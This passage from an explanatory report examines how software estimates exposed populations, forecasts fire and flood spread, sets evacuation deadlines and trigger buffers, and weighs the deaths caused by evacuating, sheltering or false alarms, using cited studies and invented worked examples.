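The scaling is the weak point, because it corrects for missing phones only if the people without them are in the same places as the people with them. In the invented town, suppose an app company normally detects one phone for every ten people. It detects 225 phones belonging to residents and correctly estimates 2,250 people. But the camp is for children and keeps their phones in a locker, so the company detects only the ten staff phones that run the app and estimates 100 people instead of 700. Small children,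 some old people, people who cannot afford a phone and people who have switched theirs off are missed in the same way, while someone who also carries a work phone may be counted twice.

Phone data can also fail during a disaster. When a tower loses power, as some did in Los Angeles in January 2025, the phones around it disappear from the network's records, which could look like a successful evacuation on a map. Software that interpreted it that way would undercount the people in danger at the same time as they stopped receiving phone alerts.

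People without phones are missing from phone-based estimates, and they also don't receive wireless alerts. If an official used phone data to check whether an alert had reached everyone, the data would leave these people out, and the alert would seem to have reached a larger share of the population than it had.

### How wrong the grids are

Population grids are hard to test because nobody has true counts for most small cells. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tested five grids in rural areas using counts of people displaced by reservoirs. Before a large reservoir fills, the people living in the valley have to move, and the authorities usually count them because they are owed compensation. The paper compared these counts for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries with the number of people the grids showed inside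 each reservoir's outline five to nine years before the dam was finished.

All five grids showed far fewer people than the authorities had moved. WorldPop was 53% too low, LandScan 68% and GHS-POP 84%. The WorldPop and LandScan figures cover only 63 of the reservoirs, because those grids begin in 2000. WorldPop's shortfall shrank from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010, the last year the researchers could test. They suspected that rural censuses were missing people, and asked whether estimates of the world's population might be too low as a result.

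The makers of the grids, including the WorldPop, LandScan and GHS-POP teams, rejected this in *Reply to* (Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, 2026). Their main point is that the models use one fixed map of lakes and rivers for every year, so a reservoir that filled in 2008 may appear as water in the grid for 2000 as well. The models put nobody in water, so they move the valley's people to nearby cells. Uhl and colleagues therefore describe these people as misplaced rather than missing, and estimate that reservoirs cause this for less than 2% of the world's rural population.

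WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the differences between the grids largely disappear if one also counts the people within five kilometres of the reservoirs. This fits the explanation, although grids that start from similar censuses could agree and all be wrong.

A second group, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), some of whom have worked on population mapping, raised other problems in *Billions uncounted?*. They point out that people often leave long before a dam is finished. The Brombachsee reservoir project in Germany took almost 30 years from inception to completion, and the authorities bought up the settlements in the valley soon after it began. A grid that showed an empty valley ten years before completion would have been right, but the comparison would have scored it as an undercount. They also note that 203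 of the 307 reservoirs are in China. Without China, WorldPop's shortfall grows to 71%, while that of GRUMP, another of the five grids, falls from 67% to 12%. The overall average hardly changes, but the ranking of the grids depends so much on one country that it is not much help in choosing between them.

Koebe and colleagues' objection that percentages exaggerate small misses is weaker. At another German reservoir, about 13 people lived in the valley, so a grid that showed seven would be nearly 50% too low. The objection does undermine the study's result for Germany, which rests on three reservoirs and about 100 people. But it barely affects the headline figures, because Láng-Ritter and colleagues added up the people at all the reservoirs before calculating the percentage, and the large reservoirs make up most of the total.

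In a note later added to Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, the Finnish researchers concede that people who "may not have been mapped in the right place" could still have been counted.

That settles much of the argument about the size of the world's population, but it is less reassuring for evacuations. If a grid places a riverside hamlet three kilometres up the hill, the total for the province is still correct, but the estimate of people exposed to a flood omits the whole hamlet. But the 53% figure can't be applied to floods, because the fixed water maps cause their largest errors where a new lake has covered a valley, and an ordinary river valley where people still live has no such lake on the map. The grids have also changed. WorldPop rebuilt its grid in 2025 with better building maps, and its before-and-after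 images include a rural area where the old version showed people in only one cell, although settlements were visible all around it.

Two other tests point to the same weakness at small scales. For GHS-POP, Pesaresi and colleagues report an "allocation accuracy" of 83% for residents in cells of 100 m, which suggests that roughly one resident in six was placed in the wrong cell. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* tested an older WorldPop method on an invented population for the Khomas region of Namibia, where the true count for every cell was known. The researchers gave the method census totals from this population, some deliberately out of date. They concluded that figures for a single neighbourhood would probably be wrong, and that old census data contributed less to the errors than they had expected others to assume. Most of the error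 came from how the method divided people between town and country.

LandScan is the hardest to test, since no census counts people where they are at noon. Lebakula and colleagues compared it with the 2021 population of American census tracts, which typically have around 4,000 residents, and found an average difference of about 1,626 people per tract. They take this as a sign that the model places people in offices, schools and shops rather than at home, as it should. It probably does, but the comparison cannot show whether it puts the right number in each place.

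None of these studies compared an exposure estimate with the number of people actually inside an evacuation area on the day. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that a population grid is more reliable for a whole county than for a few streets, which is often all an evacuation order covers.

### The people an estimate misses

Visitors are the largest group missing from a population grid that counts only residents, and they tend to gather in dangerous places such as beaches, riverbanks and wooded hills. They may need an evacuation order most, because they don't know the roads or the local signs of trouble. Campers are even harder to find, because they sleep in tents and there is no building for a satellite to detect.

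The software counts people who work at night as being at home, even when they are at a hospital or warehouse. A separate population grid for nighttime helps only if its makers have good data on who works where at night.

Population grids miss recent arrivals because the census was taken before they came. The 2025 figures in GHS-POP are projections, and WorldPop warns that its grid does not account for sudden displacement by war or disaster. Oak Ridge tries to adjust for such movements by hand. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it used media reports and damage maps to move people between areas in its estimates. But its grid is released yearly, and evacuees can fill a neighbouring town in an afternoon. If the fire then turns towards that town, the grid will show the usual population and leave out the evacuees.

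### A headcount and the ability to leave

Even a perfect count would not show who can get out. WorldPop breaks down its population estimates by age and sex, which is useful but only a rough guide, since many 85-year-olds drive and some 30-year-olds cannot climb stairs. The age figures are also based on census districts, so averaging across a district can hide the concentration of older people in a care home.

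The danger to a resident depends partly on whether they can drive, walk and hear a warning. A person who cannot drive needs a lift, and may have one if a neighbour or relative is at home with a car. A person who cannot walk far may be unable to reach the bus stop, and may need a vehicle that takes a wheelchair. A person who is deaf, or who takes out hearing aids at night, may sleep through the siren and the phone. A correct count of the residents of Paradise would not have shown which residents were older or disabled, as most of those who died there in 2018 were.

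Some of this information exists outside the grids. Counties can keep lists of care homes and hospitals, and some ask residents to register if they will need help. But registration is voluntary and the lists go out of date, so a household that isn't listed may still need help.

The clearance time, which is how long people need to leave, depends heavily on these differences. One zone might have 2,000 people in a suburb where nearly every house has a car, and another might have 60 people in a nursing home. The suburb might empty in an hour, while the nursing home needs ambulances, staff and somewhere with beds for its residents. Software that ranked the zones by headcount would send its first order to the suburb, even though the nursing home needs to start earlier.

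## How software decides which areas must leave, and by when

Before software can propose an evacuation order, it has to forecast where a fire or flood will spread and when it will arrive, turn that forecast into a list of zones, and work out how late people in each zone can start leaving and still get out. Each step relies on uncertain numbers, and the errors can add up to hours.

### Running the forecast many times

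A fire simulator divides the land into cells, often 30 metres across. For each cell, it calculates how fast a fire would spread, given the vegetation, its dryness, the slope and the wind. Working outwards from the burning cells, it then adds up the time the fire would take to cross each cell to estimate when it would reach every other cell.

A single run of the simulator is bound to be wrong somewhere because nobody knows the wind on every slope, so forecasters run it many times with slightly different inputs. If the fire reaches a cell in 30 of 100 runs, they put the chance of it reaching that cell at 30%.

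Fox-Hughes, Bridge and colleagues, in *An evaluation of wildland fire simulators used operationally in Australia*, tested how much such inputs matter by replaying ten past fires. They ran two of the four simulators 201 times per fire, changing one input at a time. They moved the ignition point by up to 200 metres, the start time by up to half an hour and the amount of fuel by up to 20%, and varied the wind by as much as past local forecasts had been wrong. No simulator was clearly better than the rest, so a fire agency can't remove the uncertainty by buying a different one.

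Flood forecasters can do the same with rain. *Inunda* (2026), which presents a fast new flood simulator, simulates the Texas flood of July 2025 using 18 different rainfall forecasts. The flood probability for each cell on the map is the share of runs in which the water there gets deeper than 10 centimetres. Nearly six hours before the peak, about 95 square kilometres around Kerrville had at least an even chance of flooding. Less than two hours before the peak, that area had shrunk to 36 square kilometres. An official who waited for the later forecast could have left more than half of the original area out of the evacuation order, but would have had four hours less to evacuate the rest.

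These probabilities measure only how much the runs disagree, so they don't reflect errors that all the runs share. In the Texas case, even a run using radar-observed rainfall put the river's peak about 3.5 metres too low, partly because the terrain map was too coarse to show the channel properly.

### From map cells to zones

Fire forecasts are made for grid cells, but evacuation orders usually name pre-drawn zones. Software can turn a forecast into orders with a rule, such as ordering a zone to evacuate if the fire enters it in more than half of the simulation runs. The right threshold depends on how much harm late orders and needless orders do.

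The decision also depends on how the software combines the cells. Suppose the wind carries the fire into the northern end of a zone in 30 runs out of 100, and into the southern end in 30 others. No cell has a probability above 30%, yet the fire enters the zone in 60 runs. Under the rule above, a program would order an evacuation if it counted every run in which the fire enters the zone, but not if it checked only the cell with the highest probability.

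Some software alerts people individually instead of by zone. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, a prototype phone app that uses the weather and the distance to the fire to score the danger around each user. It then sends an alert and an escape route in the user's language, or tells the user to call 911 if it finds no safe route. No official approves the alert. The developers have reported only informal observations of how the app behaved on past fires in Colorado. An app like this could warn someone whose zone has no order yet, but it might also send thousands of people down the same road, because it plans each person's route separately.

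### The latest time to decide

Once software has picked a zone, it has to add up the time needed to send and deliver the order and the clearance time, which starts when people receive the order.

In this example, a fire is approaching the invented riverside town from the last section. It endangers 2,950 people, who travel an average of 2.5 to a car. The only road out carries 600 cars an hour, and forecasters expect the fire to arrive in 210 minutes.

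| Stage | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sending and receiving the order | Assumed | 25 |
| Getting ready | Assumed | 30 |
| Driving out | 2,950 ÷ 2.5 = 1,180 cars; 1,180 ÷ 600 per hour | 118 |
| Total | | 173 |

The clearance time is 148 minutes, and the whole process takes 173 minutes. If the stages run one after another, somebody has to decide within 210 − 173 = 37 minutes.

Suppose the software uses the lower estimate of 1,500 people. It calculates that 600 cars will need only an hour to leave, and sets the deadline at minute 95. If officials wait until then, the first cars set off at minute 150. When the fire arrives, 600 cars have left, but 580 cars with about 1,450 people are still in town.

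The calculation is just as sensitive to delays in sending the order. If sending it took 67 minutes, as it did in Altadena, the deadline would have passed five minutes before the forecast came in.

In a real evacuation, people don't all pack for exactly 30 minutes and then start driving at the same time. If enough of them leave immediately to fill the road, the rest can pack while the first cars drive out, and the deadline moves from 37 minutes to 67. But a crash that halved the road's capacity would lengthen the driving alone to 236 minutes, longer than the fire takes to arrive. The calculation also leaves out smoke, and people who have no car or cannot get into one without help.

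Traffic simulations estimate how long an evacuation will take by moving each car along the road network. In *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models*, Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) simulated the evacuation of Julian, a small Californian town, 100 times. They assumed that 744 households would set off at different moments in the first 80 minutes and all leave by the same road. Getting 95% of the evacuees out took 141 to 160 minutes with an average of two cars per household, and 268 to 292 minutes with four.

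The assumed number of cars therefore mattered far more than chance. Li and colleagues give 160 minutes a 100% probability of being long enough, but this means only that none of their 100 runs took longer. In every run, they assumed that everyone was at home, heard the warning at the same moment and obeyed it.

Some towns have had no estimate of how long it would take to evacuate them. Officials in Paradise did not know this precisely before the 2018 fire, according to *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas and Emergency Traffic Management* (2020).

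### Trigger points

Fire commanders often avoid having to make calculations during a fire by choosing a trigger point, a line on the ground. Once the fire crosses it, people must leave. In Colorado's 2012 Waldo Canyon Fire, firefighters used a ridge above the Mountain Shadows neighbourhood. Ridges, rivers and roads work well because people are more likely to notice when a fire crosses a prominent feature (Li, 2017).

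But a ridge gives enough warning only if a fire would take at least as long to get from there to the town as the town would take to empty. In 2005 Thomas Cova, Philip Dennison and two colleagues proposed calculating where the line should go, and *WUIVAC* (Dennison, Cova and Moritz, 2007) applied the method to Julian.

The WUIVAC model starts with how fast fire would spread from each grid cell in eight directions, and converts those speeds into travel times between neighbouring cells. It then works backwards from the town, adding up the times along the fastest path a fire could take, and stops when the total equals the time the town needs to evacuate. The cells where it stops form a ring around the town, which its developers call a trigger buffer.

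The ring extends farther upwind because fire spreads faster with the wind. If a fire moves 20 metres a minute with the wind and 2 metres a minute against it, the line for a town that needs 173 minutes to evacuate is about 3.5 kilometres away upwind and 350 metres away downwind. If a stronger wind doubles the fire's speed, the upwind line moves out to nearly 7 kilometres.

Officials have to choose between a fixed and a moving ring around the town, which triggers an evacuation when fire crosses it. They can calculate a fixed ring for the worst winds on record and approve it before the fire season. This gives them a pre-authorised trigger that anyone can check on a map, but on calmer days people will have to leave earlier than necessary. Or they can let software redraw the ring every hour from the latest wind forecast. The ring then fits the day's conditions better, but officials won't have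 approved each new version.

Larsen, Dennison and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating dynamic wildfire evacuation trigger buffers using the 2003 Cedar Fire*, tested the hourly version on a neighbourhood near San Diego with about 160 homes and a single road out. They concluded that the model would probably have triggered an evacuation in time. The three-hour line lay up to 1,400 metres beyond the fire's recorded position three hours before it reached the neighbourhood. This was a generous margin, since the fire covered only 1.6 kilometres in that time.

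The wind forecast behind this result was poor. At 3 a.m. the forecast wind was 45 to 55 kilometres an hour, while two weather stations in the region measured 27 and 14.5. By 6 a.m. the forecast wind was from the north-west, but the stations still measured it from the east-north-east. So the one-hour line bulged towards the north-west, while the fire came from the east. The model's errors were on the safe side in this fire, but errors like these could easily have led it to underestimate the danger in another.

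Trigger lines can also show when it is too late to leave. Li and colleagues suggest calculating an inner ring from the shortest plausible evacuation time. If the fire is already inside that ring, the software should recommend a shelter-in-place order, because people who set out might get trapped on the road.

### Two uncertain times

The arrival of the fire and the evacuation both take an uncertain amount of time. Kalogeropoulos, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying dire evacuations in case of wildfire using trigger boundaries*, treat each as a range of possible values. Their measure starts from a ratio that Kalogeropoulos, in *Avoiding Dire Wildfire Evacuations with Probabilistic Trigger Boundaries*, writes out:

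β = (average time available − average time required) ÷ √(SD of time available² + SD of time required²)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary around their average. A higher β means people are more likely to get out before the fire arrives.

In the invented town, the average time available is 210 minutes and the average time required is 173. If their standard deviations are 40 and 20 minutes, β is 37 ÷ 44.7, or about 0.83. If both times also follow a bell curve and vary independently, there is about a one-in-five chance that the fire arrives before the last car has left, even if the official decides immediately. Cutting that chance to one in twenty would require an average gap of about 74 minutes between the two times, so the official would have had to decide 37 minutes before the forecast arrived. The true odds may be worse, since the wind that speeds up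 a fire can also bring trees down across the road.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues applied their method to the fire that killed 104 people in Mati, Greece, in 2018. They compared more than 500 simulated fires with an evacuation time of about 75 minutes, which they took from only four earlier simulation studies. They found that it was already too late for a safe evacuation when the fire was detected. If so, even an instant automatic order probably would not have gotten everyone out, although it might have given some people a better chance.

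### A limit on missed fire

Software that draws its own evacuation area needs a cut-off, the probability above which it marks a map cell as dangerous. In *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping*, Dayan (2026) chose the cut-off with conformal risk control, a statistical method that keeps the average rate of a chosen error below a set limit. The error was failing to mark a cell that burned, and the limit was 5% of all burned cells.

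The data were 18,545 square map patches from fires in the United States. Each patch had 64 by 64 cells, with 12 layers of information such as elevation, wind, drought, vegetation and where the fire was that day. Dayan used 70% of the patches to train three models to predict which cells would be burning the next day. LightGBM predicts each cell separately, while the other two models, both neural networks, also use the surrounding cells. Dayan used another 15% of the patches to set the cut-off and the last 15% to test it.

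With an ordinary 50% cut-off, LightGBM missed 93% of the burning cells, and the two neural networks missed 61% and 28.5%. Only about 5% of the cells burned, so the models rarely gave any cell a high probability.

Conformal risk control sets the cut-off using cells known to have burned. Suppose the patches set aside for this purpose contain 1,000 such cells. The method ranks them by the probability the model gave each one and puts the cut-off at the 51st lowest, so at most 50 cells, or 5%, fall below it. For one of the neural networks, this gave a cut-off probability of just 0.2%.

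On the test patches, the three models missed between 5.2% and 5.9% of burning cells, which is slightly over the limit but within the margin of error. The method works with any model, but a weak one has to mark much more land. LightGBM marked 63% of all cells as dangerous. The neural networks marked about 15%, and even then roughly two of every three marked cells did not burn.

Dayan also tried sorting the land into three classes, "evacuate", "safe" and "monitor", the last meaning that a person should review the cell. The calculation treated a missed fire as worse than a false alarm and allowed for fires becoming up to 10% more or less common. Because so few cells burned, this lowered the cut-off for "safe" to zero. No model classed any land as safe, and between 85% and 96% of it went to human review. The maps missed no fires, but only because they had no safe class. A duty officer who received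 such a map would still have to judge nearly all of it alone. Dayan proposes setting the two cut-offs separately, which should bring back a safe class, but has not tested this.

The 5% limit depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the fires used to set the cut-off and future fires must be statistically alike, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. Dayan's test came close to meeting this assumption because all the patches came from the same collection, but a real fire season might not. Suppose a wind stronger than any in the data carries embers several kilometres ahead of the flames, and the model gives the cells there a 0.1% probability of burning. That is below the 0.2% cut-off, so the map leaves them unmarked, and they burn. The share of missed cells could then be 40% or 80%. This would not contradict the mathematics, because the 5% limit applies only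 when the assumption holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit is an average over all burning cells. With twenty fires of equal size, the software would meet the limit if it caught nineteen completely and missed all of the twentieth. The limit also doesn't depend on where people live, so the missed 5% could include the only village on the map.

### How forecasts do in extreme events

California's fire agency, CAL FIRE, uses commercial software to predict how new fires will spread. Cardil's *Performance of operational fire spread models in California* compared the software's predictions with satellite and aerial tracking of 1,853 fires from 2019 to 2021. On average, the predicted speed was off by 47%. The error was 26% in shrubland and about 67% in timber, where the software tended to underestimate the fire's speed.

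If the software underestimated the fire's speed by 47%, the fire forecast to reach the invented town in 210 minutes would arrive in 111, more than an hour before the last car got out. The researchers, who included staff of the software's maker and CAL FIRE, still judged the models accurate enough for use in the first hours of a fire. But their simulations ran automatically, without the corrections analysts normally make by hand, and an evacuation system with no person involved would rely on the same kind of uncorrected forecast.

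Towns are a further problem because many fire models treat built-up land as if it could not burn. In *Three fuel models for predicting urban fire spread*, Christopher Moran and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work which found that models must treat buildings as fuel to predict fire spread reliably. They offer emergency managers a way to do this, which they describe as a stopgap.

Flood forecasts also get timing wrong. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) report in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* that the US government's National Water Model typically gets the time of a flood peak wrong by 7 to 8 hours. Their own model, which combines machine learning with the physics of rivers, reduces the error to between 4.5 and 6 hours. Both models used recorded weather, so a real forecast would add errors in the predicted rain. In the Texas flood, *Inunda*'s forecasts from five or six hours ahead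 showed far too small a rise. Those from about two hours ahead nearly matched the simulation based on observed rain, but they left much less time to act.

*Hapi* (2026) compares a new AI model with GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system, for Hurricane Helene in 2024. In the places with the highest flows, GloFAS forecasts made one day ahead predicted only 26% of the flow in the system's own later reconstruction, and those made three days ahead predicted 12%. The AI model predicted 42% and 19%.

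A system can give useful warnings even if its forecasts are always too low. *AIFL* (2026), another AI model of river flow, issues alerts when a forecast is extreme compared with the model's other forecasts. This works for warning that a river will flood badly, but it is much less useful for choosing evacuation zones, because which streets flood depends on how high the water actually gets.

Whether AI will help or hurt in the worst events is still unsettled. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 studies, finds that AI weather models mostly beat the leading physics-based model overall but do worse on record-breaking events, which lie outside the data they learned from. Only a handful of the studies looked at such events. For now, the forecasts an automatic order would rely on tend to be least reliable in the events where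 an order matters most. Results in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) suggest that this weakness may not be permanent. Its AI rainfall model kept forecasting extreme rain before the Missouri flood of July 2026, while other models predicted less and changed more from run to run, though these results come from the developer's own case studies.

### Predicting who will leave

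A deadline also depends on how many people obey the order. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) estimated this from Facebook location data for the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. In the Eaton Fire's evacuation zones, the share of people who had left peaked at about 40%, lower than in the Palisades Fire. Eleven map squares had both heavy damage and low evacuation. Facebook users are not a perfect sample of residents, but a simulation that assumes full compliance clearly overestimates how many people will leave.

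If the calculation uses the realistic figure and assumes that only 40% of the people in the invented town leave, they fill 472 cars and need 47 minutes on the road. The deadline then moves from 37 minutes to 108, although 1,770 people are still at home. If officials relied on that later deadline and everyone obeyed, the order would come 71 minutes too late. Officials can use expected compliance to decide how many rescuers to send, but it is dangerous to delay an order because of it.

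More people may also leave than expected, because residents outside the zone often go too. Researchers call this shadow evacuation. Another 400 cars on the town's only road would lengthen the evacuation by 40 minutes, more than the 37 minutes to spare.

It is especially hard to predict when people will leave. In *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, Polock, Dutta and Das (2026) trained three models on survey answers from 853 people in fire-prone parts of California, Colorado and Oregon. The models used facts such as household size, pets and number of cars to predict whether someone would leave early or late, and were right only 53% to 62% of the time. They were right about how people would travel 86% to 89% of the time, but most people drive, so a model can score well by always predicting a car.

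Polock and colleagues think departure times depend on things a survey can't capture, such as smoke, alerts and how close the fire is. Live traffic or phone data could show some of these effects, but only once people have started to leave, and the software has to set its deadline before then.

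## What false, late and unnecessary orders cost

A forecast can estimate the chance that a fire will reach a town, but not how high that chance should be before people leave. That threshold depends on how much harm an evacuation order would prevent and how much it would cause, since some people die as a result of being evacuated.

### How likely the danger has to be

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model for choices like this. On a cold night, a fruit grower can pay to heat the orchard or risk losing the crop to frost. Heating is worthwhile if the chance of frost times the value of the fruit saved exceeds the price of the fuel. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, used the same kind of comparison to work out when officials should evacuate the area around a volcano.

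For an evacuation, the rule is to give the order when:

p × B > C

Suppose the danger arrives with probability p, the order would avert harm B if it does, and moving people causes harm C whether or not it does. Officials should give the order when pB is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/B.

The first of two invented cases is the riverside town from the last section, with 2,950 people. Evacuating them would cause 0.1 expected deaths, or one death in every ten such evacuations on average, and would prevent 20 deaths if the fire came. The second is a care home with 40 frail residents. Evacuating them would cause 5 expected deaths and would also prevent 20 if the fire came.

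| | Deaths from moving (C) | Deaths averted if the fire comes (B) | Threshold (C/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Care home | 5 | 20 | 25% |

If the chance of fire is 5%, an order averts one expected death in either place. That is ten times the harm of moving the town, but only a fifth of the harm of moving the care home. Software that used a 0.5% threshold everywhere would empty the care home, and four more people would die, on average, than if the residents had stayed. Software that used 25% everywhere would leave the townspeople at risk. A compromise threshold of 3% would still fail to evacuate the town when it should, at chances between 0.5% and 3%, and would evacuate the care home when it shouldn't, at chances between 3% and 25%.

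The rule also produces many false alarms. If the town always evacuated at exactly a 0.5% chance of fire, 199 of every 200 orders would be for a fire that never came, and all 200 would be correct decisions. A count of false alarms therefore can't show whether an official or a program decided well. In mid-2026 hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated because forecasters expected huge swells to flood the coast. The damage was limited, and some people called the order an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) point out in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that one buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres. Whether such waves flood a particular street depends on the tide, the shape of the seabed and other details that models capture imperfectly.

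A late order has a higher threshold because it averts less harm. If only half the townspeople can get out before the fire arrives, B falls to about 10 and the threshold doubles to 1%. C may also rise. For example, moving hospital patients becomes harder and riskier once a storm has cut the power and damaged the roads, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*.

### Deaths from moving people

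The invented town's figure of 0.1 deaths is in line with the death rate in the evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005. At least 2.5 million people fled the Texas coast, and many spent a day in traffic in extreme heat. By the usual estimates, about 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 on a bus that caught fire near Dallas while carrying care-home residents. That is roughly one death per 25,000 people, or 0.12 deaths in a town of 2,950.

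The best evidence on how evacuation harms frail people comes from Japan. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. According to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the move, from causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure. Among patients who left certain hospitals between 15 and 26 March, 48% had died by the end of the year.

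Many of those patients were already very ill, so the 48% figure doesn't show how many of them the move killed. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* compares patients who arrived at one hospital on those dates with care-home residents, but those residents had evacuated too.

In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) followed the 328 people who were living in five care homes in the city of Minamisoma on the day of the earthquake. By around the end of 2011, 75 had died. The death rate was 2.68 times the rate before the earthquake. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, while the distance travelled made no clear difference. Because all the residents were evacuated, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the evacuation from that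 of the earthquake.

A later study, *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015), compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two in the neighbouring city of Soma that had not evacuated. Survival curves adjusted for age, sex and care needs imply that about 21% of the evacuated residents died within 90 days, against about 9% in Soma. In a home with 40 residents, that gap of 12 percentage points is about five deaths, the same number as in the invented example.

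This figure is probably too high for a typical home. Murakami and colleagues chose the three homes for their location and records, but Nomura and colleagues had found the largest rises in the death rate at these same three.

Murakami and colleagues compared the evacuation with the radiation it avoided by estimating the days of life lost to each. The 191 residents lost about 11,000 days in total to the rapid evacuation, or 58 each, though the shock of the disaster itself might account for 880 of the total. If residents and staff had instead waited 90 days for a planned move, they would have lost 27 days in total to radiation. Even with a dose of 100 millisieverts in the first year, the top of the international reference range for emergencies, they would have lost 5,800 days in total.

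These numbers leave out the harm of the later move and of spending 90 days in a home short of medicine, so they don't establish that the evacuation was a terrible mistake. Also, nobody knew in March 2011 whether conditions at the plant would get worse. The government had told people in this area to shelter indoors, but the homes were evacuated anyway because people feared radiation and supplies were running out. An instruction to stay inside is little use to a care home unless somebody delivers food, fuel and drugs.

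How a home moves its residents may matter as much as whether it moves them. One of the five homes Nomura and colleagues studied moved its residents only once, in suitable vehicles and with government help. Six of its 87 residents died, no more than its normal death rate would predict. But it was also a rehabilitation home with its own medical service, and a home with sicker residents that made a similar journey had nearly four times its own usual death rate. If good preparation reduced the deaths from moving the invented home from five to one, its threshold would drop from 25% to 5%. Software that stored one value for all care homes would not account for these differences.

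Research on American hurricanes also shows that both evacuating and staying carry risks. Care-home residents who evacuated during Hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike were more likely to die than those who stayed, according to earlier work cited in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. But after Hurricane Irma in 2017, a Florida care home lost power to its air conditioning and 12 residents died, many of them from the heat. *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* estimates 262 more deaths than expected within 30 days among some 61,600 care-home residents in the state. That total covers residents exposed to the storm, so it doesn't show whether evacuating or staying was safer.

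### When staying inside is safer

Comparing an evacuation with doing nothing is often the wrong comparison, because officials can also tell people to shelter in place. This works well against a brief toxic release, since a closed building lets in outside air slowly. If the cloud's strength is constant, the dose indoors as a share of the dose outdoors while the cloud passes is:

1 − (1 − e^(−at)) ÷ (at)

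Suppose a hazardous cloud takes 30 minutes to pass, and the air leaking into a building each hour equals half the building's volume. Someone who stays indoors breathes in about 12% of the dose they would get by staying outdoors. Someone who spends ten of those minutes driving through the cloud, in a car that gives no protection, breathes in 33%.

If the leak lasts four hours, a person who stays indoors gets 57% of a much larger outdoor dose, while a person who makes the ten-minute drive gets 4%. Software therefore needs an estimate of how long the leak will last to choose between the two orders. It also has to send a second message when the cloud has gone, because residents who keep the windows shut go on breathing the gas left in the house. After the 30-minute cloud, that gas is still at about 22% of the outdoor strength.

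A wildfire can also make leaving more dangerous than staying. Suppose the fire is now only 100 minutes from the invented town. Sending the order and packing take 55 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes for driving. In that time 450 of the 1,180 cars get out, and the fire catches the other 1,825 people on the road or about to leave. If 5% of them die, that is 91 deaths. If everyone had sheltered in solid buildings and 1% had died, there would have been about 30. At these death rates, evacuating is better only if the fire catches fewer than one person in five, which requires the fire to be at least about 150 minutes away.

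Both rates are invented, and the real rate for sheltering depends heavily on the building. Most people who died in the Paradise fire were in their own homes. A program that recommends sheltering needs data on whether there is a nearby building that won't burn.

Even sending people to a shelter in the next room or down the street can harm them. In Israel, 2,138 people went to hospital with injuries or acute anxiety from the rush to shelters between the start of the war with Iran and 30 March 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Over 2,000 Israelis injured rushing to shelters since start of war* (2026). Only five had serious injuries, and all of them were 70 or older. A single siren poses very little risk to a healthy adult but a real risk to an 80-year-old who has to take the stairs at night.

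### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Officials often fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore the next order. Even a small effect of this kind would raise the threshold for ordering an evacuation. Suppose each false alarm in the invented town leads 1% of people to stay behind the next time the danger is real. That adds 0.2 expected deaths to the 0.1 from the evacuation itself, which roughly triples the threshold, from 0.5% to 1.5%. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), drawing on earlier work, argues that the thresholds weather services use make sense only if they allow for such an effect.

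Much of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied more than 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. They had data on casualties but not on what people did, so they couldn't show that the victims had ignored warnings.

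For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents within a few weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. Their results imply that when a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower. The odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were 39% lower. But the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their impressions did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how the ratio could change behaviour if residents did not notice it, so something else about these counties may explain the result. The response rate was also only 11%.

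Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in four online surveys and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond. The actual share of tornado warnings that were false did not predict whether people acted, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, so the surveys can't show much about what would happen if false alarms became rare.

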